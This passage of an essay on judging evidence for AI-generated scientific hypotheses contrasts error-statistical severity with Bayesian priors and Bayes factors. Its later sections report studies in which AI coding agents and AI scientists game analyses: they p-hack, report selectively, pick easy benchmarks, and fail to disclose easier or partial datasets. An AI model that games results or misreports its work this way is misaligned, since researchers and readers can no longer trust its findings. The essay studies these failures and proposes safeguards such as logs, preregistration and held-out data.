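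### From a statistical claim to a theory

The explanation for a severely tested statistical claim may itself be untested, as in the example of tighter binding. Mayo and Spanos warn against treating support for a statistical effect as support for a theory that predicts it. In another of the reviews collected by Gelman and colleagues, the statistician Art Owen adds that a small p-value may result from an unmeasured variable or a faulty model instead of the cause the researcher has in mind.

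Mayo illustrates the gap with the eclipse observations of 1919. Physicists could first test whether the sun bent starlight by more than 0.87 arcseconds, the amount Newton's theory allowed. They then had to show that the sun's gravity caused the extra bending. Defenders of Newton proposed other causes, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction, and physicists had to rule these out one by one. Precise estimates of the bending came only with radio observations of quasars in the 1960s. At each stage, physicists had severely tested only part of Einstein's theory.

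The CDO1 claim would need the same scrutiny. Kosmos proposed that the gene helps control the response to radiation, but the audit tested only whether the two were correlated. The responding genes were especially common in the basal-like subtype of breast cancer. If CDO1 is also more active in that subtype, the subtype could explain the correlation even if CDO1 has no effect on the response. New cell lines might show the same correlation for the same reason. Comparing lines within one subtype would test that explanation, and switching CDO1 off before irradiating the cells would test whether the gene affects the response.

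## The Bayesian account: how far the evidence should move the odds

A doctor who knows how severely researchers have tested a drug still does not know how probable it is that the drug works. Bayesians calculate this with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H1 after seeing data x:

p(H1|x) = p(H1) × p(x|H1) / p(x)

The difficult term is p(x), the overall probability of the data, because calculating it requires a list of every hypothesis that might be true. Dividing this equation by the same equation for a rival hypothesis, H0, removes it:

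p(H1|x) / p(H0|x) = [p(H1) / p(H0)] × [p(x|H1) / p(x|H0)]

From left to right, the terms are the posterior odds, the prior odds and the Bayes factor. The odds give the probability of H1 directly only if one of the two hypotheses must be true, as with "the gene variant affects the response" and "the variant has no effect". If H1 is instead "the variant makes the drug bind more tightly", both hypotheses could be false, because the variant could work in some other way.

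Van Dongen and colleagues use a conventional scale on which a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence, one between 10 and 30 is strong, and one above 100 is extreme. The factor of 16 in the imaginary gene trial was therefore strong evidence. But the scale describes how far the odds move, and a claim from a system with a hit rate of 1 in 100 started with such low odds that its probability rose to only 14%.

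### What a specific prediction can gain

The formula has no term for severity. Van Dongen and colleagues think severity belongs earlier, when researchers choose the hypotheses and design the experiment. They imagine veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder who receive psychotherapy, either alone (treatment A) or with the drug MDMA (treatment B). Under a vague hypothesis, A's success rate is below 50% and B's is above 50%. Under a specific hypothesis, A's is between 20% and 30% and B's is between 70% and 80%.

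Each hypothesis is compared with a model that treats every pair of success rates as equally plausible. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of those pairs, and the specific one covers 1%. The table gives the Bayes factors for three possible results with 20 patients per treatment. The first row comes from van Dongen and colleagues, and the other two come from applying their method to less favourable results.

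| Successes with A | Successes with B | Specific hypothesis | Vague hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

If the two treatments do equally well, the odds on the specific hypothesis fall by a factor of about 15, while the odds on the vague one do not change. Because the vague hypothesis covers a quarter of the possibilities, its Bayes factor cannot exceed 4, however many patients take part. The limit for the specific hypothesis is 100, and its Bayes factor already reaches 4.4 with only four patients per treatment and a result in the middle of its predicted ranges.

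Before an experiment, researchers can calculate how much evidence to expect from it by averaging the size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor over all possible results. With 20 patients per treatment, this average is 6.3 for the specific hypothesis and 3.1 for the vague one. For van Dongen and colleagues, severity matters to a Bayesian because a risky prediction makes a test more likely to give strong evidence for or against the hypothesis.

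They also want a low chance of misleading evidence. Suppose researchers treat a Bayes factor above 3 as evidence for an effect and one below 1/3 as evidence against it. In one of their examples, with 36 people in each of two groups, a study of a real but modest effect would produce misleading evidence against the effect 9.6% of the time and an inconclusive result 55.1% of the time. With 190 people per group, it would produce misleading evidence at most about 1% of the time.

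### Is a hypothesis risky in itself?

Van Dongen and colleagues criticise Mayo for neglecting specificity, since her definition of severity does not require a claim to make a precise prediction. Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test. Forecasting rain in Turin on the third, fourth and seventh is very risky if someone checks the dates, but hardly risky if the forecaster will count any wet month as a success. In Mayo's account, error probabilities capture this difference because they measure how easily a false claim would have passed the test.

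Specific claims can still do well on Mayo's account. Mayo (2022) writes in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* that theories with high content have more chances to fail, and that they achieve high severity if they pass a test that probably would have found their flaws.

Mayo also objects that a Bayes factor only compares a hypothesis with a chosen rival, and both may be poor. In the veterans' example, with 5 and 15 successes, the specific hypothesis has "strong" evidence in its favour. But if every pair of success rates was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that both rates lie in the predicted ranges has risen from 1% to only about 17%. The Bayes factor is correct, but a reader who saw only the word "strong" could easily think the experiment had established the ranges.

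The two sides disagree less about specificity than about how to assess the evidence once the data are in. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayes factor then depends only on the observed data, in line with the likelihood principle. Mayo concludes that their requirement of a low chance of misleading evidence cannot affect the final assessment. If someone chose the ranges after seeing the 5 and 15 successes, the Bayes factor would still be 16.5, even though the prediction had no risk of failing. A laboratory can satisfy both sides by asking an AI scientist for a narrow numerical range and recording it before the experiment.

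### Source and explanation as reasons for a prior

Bayesians can also incorporate the other two criteria. A source's track record affects the prior odds. If 2% of a system's hypotheses are true, a new one starts at odds of 1 to 49, unless something distinguishes it from the rest.

A good explanation can raise those odds, but by how much depends on how often false claims come with equally good explanations. Suppose an AI scientist writes a plausible mechanism for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. A plausible mechanism then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost worthless. Now suppose a pharmacologist tries to reverse each explanation, and that half of the explanations for true claims resist, compared with a tenth of those for false claims. An explanation that resists multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the probability from 2% to about 9%. (All these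 rates are invented, and nobody should count the same explanation twice by also including it in the hit rate.)

The source of a report also affects the Bayes factor, because readers rarely see the test themselves. If 1 in 50 reports from a source announces a positive result whatever the truth, because of a coding error or invented data, a positive report from that source cannot have a Bayes factor above 50, even if its p-value is one in a billion. The probability of a claim that started at 2% could not rise much above 50%. A second report from the same source might repeat the error, so readers would need a report from a different tester.

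The Bayesian account partly reconciles the three criteria. Track record and explanation set the starting odds, tests move them, and enough good tests will outweigh almost any starting point. But people can still disagree about the starting odds, and the formula cannot settle who is right. A biologist who finds the proposed mechanism convincing might start at 30%, and a sceptic at 1%. After a test with a Bayes factor of 16, the formula puts the biologist at 87% and the sceptic at 14%.

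Some Bayesians accept this. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) quotes Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who compared Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic. Logic shows what follows from the premises, not which premises to choose. Mayo finds this inadequate. In her *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997), she writes that if someone reports a degree of belief, she wants to know whether it is warranted. She also thinks a low prior is the wrong remedy for a claim found by searching the data for anything that looked impressive, because the claim may be believable and the fault lies in a test it could hardly have failed.

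The reconciliation therefore works best when the prior is based on a track record, such as the share of a system's past hypotheses that proved true or the share of similar explanations that survived testing. Without such a record, people who disagree about how much an explanation should count will disagree about the prior instead.

### One batch of 1,000 hypotheses

Suppose an AI scientist proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 (2%) are true, and a laboratory tests each one with a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%. On average, 16 of the 20 true hypotheses and 49 of the 980 false ones will pass, so only about 25% of the 65 that pass are true. Testing those 65 a second time can make up for the low proportion of true hypotheses among the original 1,000.

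The laboratory then repeats the test on the 65 with new data. About 13 of the 16 true hypotheses pass again, but only two or three of the 49 false ones do. About 15 remain, and 84% of them are true. Balayla (2020), in *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests*, gives a general formula for several positive results in a row. For a hit rate h and n tests like these, it becomes

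share of true claims = h × 0.80ⁿ / [h × 0.80ⁿ + (1 − h) × 0.05ⁿ]

The repeat adds only 65 tests to the original 1,000, but about 7 of the 20 true hypotheses will fail one of the two tests and be missed.

With a hit rate of 20%, as in the earlier gene example, 80% of the successes are real after one test. That is almost as high as the share after two tests when the hit rate is 2%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 10 of the 49 false successes arose from an age difference between carriers and non-carriers. If the repeat has the same imbalance, those 10 will pass again. About 12 false hypotheses will then survive alongside the 13 true ones, so about 52% of the surviving claims will be true instead of 84%.

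### Howson's objection

*Effectiveness of strategies to increase the validity of findings from association studies* compares such a batch to medical screening. The hit rate corresponds to how common the disease is, and power to the share of sick people the test detects. The philosopher Colin Howson used a screening example against Mayo in *Error Probabilities in Error* (1997).

In Dethier's version, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test gives the wrong result for 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. A randomly chosen person tests positive. The probability that this person has the disease is

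0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. Yet the disease hypothesis seems to have passed a severe test, since a healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time. Howson concluded that Mayo's rule of inference is unsound, because anyone who inferred disease from a positive result would be "wrong nearly all the time". He called this the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence for it.

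The same objection applies to the AI scientist's hypotheses. All 65 that passed the first test did so with a severity of at least 0.95 for the claim that an effect exists, but 49 of them are false. The philosopher Peter Achinstein makes a milder criticism, which Dethier also discusses. Achinstein thinks people want evidence to give them a reason to believe a claim, and passing a severe test may not be a good enough reason, even if Mayo commits no fallacy.

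### Mayo's reply

Mayo first answers that error statisticians may use base rates too. They developed their tests for hypotheses that have no known frequency of being true, such as a theory of gravity. For a person drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease, the probability of disease is an ordinary frequency that anyone may calculate. Dethier shows that the founders of these methods drew the same distinction, and concludes that Howson's charge of unsoundness rests on a misunderstanding. An error statistician who knew that 2% of the 1,000 hypotheses were true could therefore also report that 25% of the successes were real.

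But Mayo denies that this 25% is the probability of any one hypothesis in the batch. In *TragiComedy hour*, Mayo (2016) compares the reasoning to drawing a null hypothesis from an urn. If half the null hypotheses in the urn are true, half of all draws will produce a true one. This doesn't give the particular hypothesis drawn a probability of one half, because for a frequentist it is either true or false. In *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, Mayo and Morey (2017) argue that figures such as the 25% are irrelevant to evaluating a statistical test and distract from the evidence.

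Mayo's 1997 reply to Howson uses the example of a student called Mary. In Mary's population, 99.9% of students are not ready for college. Students who are ready always pass an admissions test, and 5% of the others pass as well. Mary passes. On Howson's reasoning, the probability that she is not ready is still 98%. If she had failed, it would have been 100%, so neither result could have shown that she was ready. If she had come from a suburb where half the students are ready, the probability that she was not ready would have been only 5% after the same pass. Mayo thinks that evidence about Mary's ability should not depend on which other students live nearby.

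A Bayesian can reply that the test counted in Mary's favour, since it raised the probability that she is ready from 0.1% to 2%. On this view, the test was too weak to overcome such a low starting point, and a second, different test would help. Mayo (2024), in *Abandon Statistical Significance and Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the same problem from a patient's point of view. If a doctor refused to call a positive result evidence until disease was probable, a single screening test could never provide evidence of a rare disease. Most Bayesians would agree with her, because they count anything that raises a claim's probability as evidence for it. The remaining disagreement is whether such evidence is enough to accept the claim.

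The example is persuasive partly because it is unfair to judge Mary by her neighbours. Dethier points out that where people live in the United States is often a good proxy for their race, which makes the worry more serious. A hypothesis about a gene cannot be treated unfairly in this way. If a laboratory rejects it because most of the system's other hypotheses were false, the people harmed are the patients who might have benefited, and the laboratory can weigh that harm against the cost of more tests.

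Mayo allows that using the population rate might give sensible results on average for someone who makes repeated bets. A laboratory working through 65 successes is almost in that position. If it built a research project on each of them, it should expect about three in four projects to fail. If the laboratory knows nothing else about a particular claim, 25% is also a reasonable betting rate for it, even if a frequentist would not call it the claim's probability. Mayo's warning matters more when the laboratory knows something else, such as that the claim concerns a well-studied protein and that the system's hit rate for such proteins is 20%.

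Her reply also shows why the probability of being right cannot be the only aim. Someone who rejected all 1,000 hypotheses without testing any would be right about 980 of them. The laboratory that accepts the 65 successes after one test and rejects the rest is right about only 947, but it has found 16 true hypotheses that the other person would have missed. Dethier makes a similar point with lotteries. The belief that a ticket will lose is very probably true, but its holder would believe the same thing if the ticket were the winner. Error probabilities measure whether a method responds to the truth, and Dethier considers that responsiveness a necessary part of knowledge. He does not think this argument or Mary's case will persuade a committed Bayesian.

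### When the hit rate is unknown or keeps changing

We do not know the hit rate of real AI scientists, meaning the share of a system's new hypotheses that are true. The 79% accuracy of the Kosmos reports measured how many of their statements held up, which is a different quantity. The philosopher Isaac Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes between being permitted to equate a probability with a base rate and being required to do so, and he allows for indeterminate probabilities. A Bayesian who cannot narrow the hit rate down can therefore carry a range of values through the calculation.

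The table does this for claims that pass one, two or three independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

| Hit rate | True after one pass | True after two passes | True after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% | 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 99.9% |

After one test with a Bayes factor of 16, a reader who thinks the hit rate is between 1% and 20% can say only that the claim's probability is between 14% and 80%. After three such tests, the range is 98% to 99.9%, and disagreement about the hit rate hardly matters. Bayesians should therefore publish the Bayes factor separately from their prior, so that readers can apply their own. They could also state the hit rate above which the claim would become more probable than not, which is about 6% for a single test.

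A laboratory can also estimate the hit rate, h, from its own results. If the false-positive rate and power are as stated, the share of hypotheses that pass should be 0.05 + 0.75h. If 65 of 1,000 pass, the estimated hit rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero. The repeat tests narrow the estimate. If 15 of the 65 pass again, the hit rate is probably between about 1% and 3%.

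The hypotheses used in such an estimate should be a random sample of the system's output. In the Co-Scientist leukaemia experiment, oncologists chose which candidates to test, so the success rate reflects the system and the oncologists together and does not show how the untested candidates would have done.

The hit rate must be estimated again for each new model version. Suppose the old version had a hit rate of 20% and the new one has a rate of 2%, perhaps because it proposes bolder ideas. A laboratory that kept using the old rate would give a claim that passed one test an 80% probability of being true, when the correct probability is 25%. A Bayesian should treat the old rate as weak evidence about the new version, widen the range of plausible hit rates, and narrow it as results come in. The new version is not necessarily worse for having a lower hit rate, since a few bold discoveries may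 be worth more than many safe ones.

Error statisticians can assess a claim without the hit rate of the model that proposed it, so a result from last year keeps its severity when the company replaces that model. This is an advantage when models change every few months. But error statisticians should then say that a severity of 0.95 is not a 95% probability that the claim is true. If someone has measured a hit rate for the current version, error statisticians should report what it implies for the batch, after asking, as Mayo (2024) does of any base rate, where it came from and whether it describes the right group of cases.

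If nobody has measured the AI system's hit rate, people assessing its claim should ask for a repeat of the test. Mayo cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that an isolated significant result is not enough and that scientists must know how to produce the effect reliably. Whatever the system's hit rate, a false claim would pass both of the laboratory's tests only once in 400 attempts. That figure may not hold if the AI system also analyses the data, because a new version may make different mistakes in the analysis. The laboratory would then need to measure the false-positive rate again, for example by giving the new version datasets that contain no effect.

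## Whether the number of analyses tried changes the evidence

A false-positive rate of 5% applies to a single test, but an AI scientist can run hundreds of tests on the same data in an afternoon and report only the best result. Bayesians and error statisticians both distrust such a report, but for different reasons, so in some cases they disagree about whether to accept the claim.

### Twenty subgroups and five looks

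Suppose a drug has no effect, and an AI scientist compares treated and untreated patients in 20 subgroups that do not overlap. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Statisticians call this kind of search "data dredging". Mayo compares it to a Texas marksman firing at a wall and then drawing a target around the tightest cluster of bullet holes.

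Optional stopping, which means deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far, has a similar effect. A researcher studying a drug might test after every 20 patients, up to 100, and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. If the drug does nothing, this procedure gives a false positive about 14% of the time. The rate would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but they share much of their data. With no limit on the number of patients, the researcher would be certain to get a false positive eventually.

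Error statisticians accept both practices if the researcher corrects for them. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, in each subgroup brings the overall rate back to just under 5%. A threshold of about 0.016 at each of the five looks does the same. But the correction depends on the number of tests, which someone who reads only the best result does not know.

### The likelihood principle

Many Bayesians think such corrections should not affect how we judge evidence, because they accept the likelihood principle. This principle holds that the evidence observed data provide about the hypotheses in a statistical model depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data, so results that could have occurred but did not are irrelevant.

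A coin gives the standard illustration. Someone tosses it 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails. The Bayes factor for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, compared with a fair one, is

(0.75⁹ × 0.25³) / 0.5¹² ≈ 4.8

The p-value, however, depends on why the tossing stopped. If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the probability of getting nine or more heads with a fair coin is 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the probability of needing 12 or more tosses with a fair coin is 0.033. The same tosses are therefore significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan. Bayesians find it absurd that the evidence should depend on the person's intentions. Error statisticians reply that the two plans are different procedures, which produce misleading results at different rates.

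Likewise, if the AI scientist reports an effect in one subgroup, the Bayes factor depends on the data from that subgroup and is the same whether the system tested 19 others or none. Mayo asks instead how probable it was that the search would find at least one subgroup with a Bayes factor that high. If this was very probable even if the drug was useless, she denies that the result is evidence of an effect.

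Bayes factors offer some protection against optional stopping. If researchers fix two precise hypotheses in advance and the first is true, the chance that the Bayes factor for the second ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, however often they check the data. But this protection disappears if they adjust the second hypothesis to fit the data. In that case the Bayes factor is exp(z²/2), where z is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. It reaches 10 when z is about 2.15, and a researcher who keeps collecting data will eventually reach that value. The limit also doesn't cover a search through 20 subgroups, because each subgroup has its own chance of producing a high Bayes factor.

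### Two reasons to reject a dredged claim

Suppose the best of the 20 subgroups has a Bayes factor of 10, and the prior probability of an effect in each subgroup was 1 in 100. The posterior odds are 10 × 1/99, or about 0.10, a probability of about 9%. A Bayesian rejects the claim because its prior probability was so low. The other 19 subgroups make no difference, provided that effects are independent across subgroups.

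Mayo rejects the claim because of the search. Suppose each Bayes factor compares "no effect" with an effect that the test would detect 80% of the time. In a single subgroup with no effect, the Bayes factor would reach 10 only about 1.3% of the time. With 20 such subgroups, at least one would reach 10 about 23% of the time. The search therefore lowers the severity from about 0.99 to 0.77, and searching 100 subgroups would lower it to 0.27.

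The verdicts differ when the prior is high. If the claim about the subgroup had a prior probability of 1 in 2, the same Bayes factor would raise it to 91%. A Bayesian would then probably accept the claim, but the severity would still be 0.77.

The better verdict depends on where the prior came from. If an earlier trial found the effect in this subgroup, the claim has support, and Mayo could accept it because of that trial while denying that the new search added much. But the prior may be high only because the subgroup sounded plausible once the result was known. This is a serious danger with language models. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude a dataset of pure noise and getting a "just-so" story for each spurious finding.

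A Bayesian also cannot lower the prior as a penalty for data dredging. The prior has to be low already, for reasons unrelated to the search. Mayo quotes the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, who asked why anyone's knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it.

Bayesians have a good defence for ignoring the number of analyses tried if their priors are accurate. If 1 in 100 subgroups has a real effect, about 9% of those with a Bayes factor of 10 will have one, however long the search that found them. If someone uses a prior of 1 in 2 when the true rate is 1 in 100, and so accepts all of these effects as real, about 91% of the accepted claims will be false. A system that searches more will produce more of these false claims.

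Even under the likelihood principle, unreported attempts matter to a reader who has not seen the data. This reader learns only that the system reported a significant effect in some subgroup. If the system would have reported one 64% of the time with a useless drug, the Bayes factor in favor of the drug working cannot exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6. A Bayesian reader of AI-written papers therefore needs to know how the system chooses what to report.

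### What coding agents find in data without effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured that rate, which is how often an agent reports a significant result when there is no real effect. They simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own code, for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The highest rate among the four was 98%. With this prompt, a report of significance from GPT-6.1-Sol alone has a Bayes factor of at most 1/0.88, or about 1.1, in favor of a real effect.

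The agents sometimes corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem, because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data. These rates do not apply to every use of the same models, because the prompt invited a search, and an agent that has to test one specific hypothesis has less room to choose.

Asher and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to pressure to produce a particular result. In 640 sessions, two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure. Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and that the agents refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this would be scientific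 misconduct. But when a prompt described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically tried different specifications, which are combinations of analytical choices such as which people to include and which variables to control for. The estimates grew most where the study design left the most room for such choices.

A language model can also misreport a result without running any analysis. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of results and varied only the instructions, collecting 480 responses. The model wrongly cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses when it was told to be brutally critical. When it was told to look hard for positive signs in a study too small to settle anything, it misjudged the evidence in all 30 responses, mostly by declaring too confidently that there was no effect. Another language model scored the responses,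 so the exact counts are uncertain.

### The same data under different instructions

Human analysts disagree too. In one project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of project with AI analysts, using three datasets, four language models and five prompts. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a low enough p-value. All analysts of a given dataset had to test the same hypothesis and estimate the same quantity.

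An AI auditor checked all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. Among the runs that passed, the rate of support for the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking prompts, depending on the dataset. The gap was largest for a randomised trial of AI assistance in programming, so a good experimental design did not prevent the problem. The auditor did remove some of the worst analyses. It excluded more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with 21% to 23% of the others.

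In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a similar effect without asking for any particular result. They gave AI agents a short description of a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. They used four research questions, with two opposing beliefs per question and 20 agents per belief, for a total of 160 final analyses. Each agent tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

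On the immigration question, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it. After Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare, the two groups' averages still differed by 0.008.

The agents' logs show how the gap arose. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap further. For example, two agents found almost the same slightly negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and added controls for them. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

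Most of the analyses therefore passed review. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160. Human experts examined 40 of the analyses, three experts to each, and a majority of the three passed 31. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 20 attempts would cost less than $35.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues got more reassuring results on the same immigration question. Their paper, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, compared 20 human teams with 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex. In all three groups, most estimates were not significantly different from zero. Adding a belief to the prompt did not meaningfully change the agents' estimates or conclusions.

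The difference probably comes partly from what the researchers asked the agents to do. Miao and colleagues had agents search at length and then choose a single result, which gave a belief many chances to influence the outcome. Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates from each run, so an agent could not change the overall findings much by favouring one of them. The studies also used different models. They suggest that the risk of bias is greatest when an agent tries many analyses and reports one.

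Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to choose the defensible approach whose result best fitted the hypothesis. This changed Claude Code's written conclusions much more than its estimates. In another version of the study, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that chance could explain. Codex changed little. Someone who checked only the numbers in Claude Code's reports would have missed most of the distortion.

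### An audit of two AI scientists

The agents in these studies analysed data that people gave them. AI scientists that write whole papers can also choose their own benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system would have seen the answers in training.

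First, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmarks, whose names gave no clue to their difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of runs where it made a choice, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist-v2 chose fairly evenly until the list included the best previous score on each benchmark. The easiest group then made up 47% of its choices, up from 18%. A method that succeeds on easy benchmarks has passed a less severe test, and readers may not realise that harder ones were available.

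Luo and colleagues next checked whether the systems used the test data during training. They changed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that had not seen those labels could not score much above 80% or 70%. The paper's results clearly show that neither system used the test data this way, although Kasirzadeh said otherwise in a talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*. Still, The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs because it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and disclosed it in neither.

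The most serious problem was how the systems chose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, which researchers use to develop a method. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment in development had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing the same experiments.

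| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores to make the choice, and The AI Scientist-v2 relied on them heavily. A test score that helps select the winner is no longer an independent check, because the winner may have won by luck on that particular test. The developers could fix this design fault by hiding the test scores until after the selection. Both systems date from 2025, so newer ones may already do this.

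### Complete logs

Logs are the most direct remedy for unreported attempts. Luo and colleagues had a language model check AI-run projects for flaws, some of which they had planted. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, and its detection rate for selective reporting rose from 32% to 67%. It also wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without that flaw, so someone would have to check what it flags.

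A log can show, for example, how many genes Kosmos compared before it chose CDO1, but it covers only one run. Someone who runs an AI scientist 20 times can submit the complete and accurate log of the best run. Journals would need to know about all the runs, perhaps from the company that provides the model, since it would be hard for an author to keep runs out of its billing records.

### Analyses fixed in advance

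If researchers choose an analysis before seeing the data, their choice cannot depend on the results. Rubin would add that choosing in advance makes no difference to severity in Popper's sense. The plan must name the one analysis that will decide the question, because AI agents may run more analyses than they planned. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code planned about 20 specifications per run and ran about 53. Human teams also ran nearly twice as many as they had planned.

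*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments in which AI agents are the participants. One example concerns anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 versions of the same test on language models, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. Researchers using the template would record the exact model version, the full wording of the prompts, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

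The last item is just as important when AI agents are the analysts. If the data already exist, a researcher can have an agent try 100 analyses overnight and then register the best one. A registered plan is therefore much more convincing when nobody has collected the data yet.

### Reporting every specification

Researchers can also run all the reasonable specifications and publish every result, an approach called multiverse analysis. This takes little work with AI agents. Miao and colleagues use multiverse analysis to calculate an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the analyses reported by human teams had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the same range, about 5% would have.

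The m-value is useful as a warning, but it is not an error probability. Jessica Hullman (2026) points out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that specifications are not random draws from anything, so the share that give a significant result has no clear meaning. The same objection applies to the m-value. If 95 of 100 agents overlook a confounding variable, the results from the five that control for it will look extreme and may be the only correct ones.

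Listing every reasonable choice is also hard. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) re-examined 207 of the analyses by Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts and found that 33% of the 1,120 recorded decisions did not fit the study's fixed list of choices. A multiverse built from that list would have left those decisions out.

### Replaying the agent

AI analysts allow one remedy that human analysts do not. Nobody can make a researcher forget the data and start again, but Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and run it repeatedly on random parts of the data. They record how often it chooses the same analysis again, and whether it does so more often when that analysis gives a low p-value. The correction is

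corrected p-value = reported p-value × (rate of choosing the analysis when it looks good / overall rate of choosing it)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. It chooses the same analysis in 60% of the replays where that analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower, but in only 25% of all replays. The corrected p-value is 0.03 multiplied by the ratio of these percentages (2.4), or 0.072, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. If the two percentages were equal, the p-value would not change.

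In simulations, this method brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues also tried it on published data. On data from a famous minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 always chose the same specification, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked good. In another application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search is therefore poor evidence that its choice was independent of the results.

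The method requires many extra runs of the same model, and the agent's way of choosing must be reasonably stable. It also does not account for selection by the person who writes the prompts. A researcher who dislikes the first answer and rewords the question has made another selection, which nobody can replay.

### Held-out data

Held-out data, which neither the agent nor the researcher sees during the search, protect against both kinds of selection. In the drug example, the AI scientist could search the 20 subgroups in half of the patients and then test the best one in the other half. The second test would have a false-positive rate of 5% however long the search was, so no one would need to count the attempts. A Bayesian and an error statistician could both use the result.

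Holding out data leaves a smaller sample for the final test. The imaginary gene trial had a power of about 80% with all 200 patients, but would have only about 50% with half of them. The held-out data must also stay hidden until the final test and be used only once. If the agent can try again after a failure, the number of attempts matters again. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital also cannot reveal a coincidence that they share with the other patients, such as the age difference between carriers and non-carriers.

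## Whether AI systems can severely test hypotheses themselves

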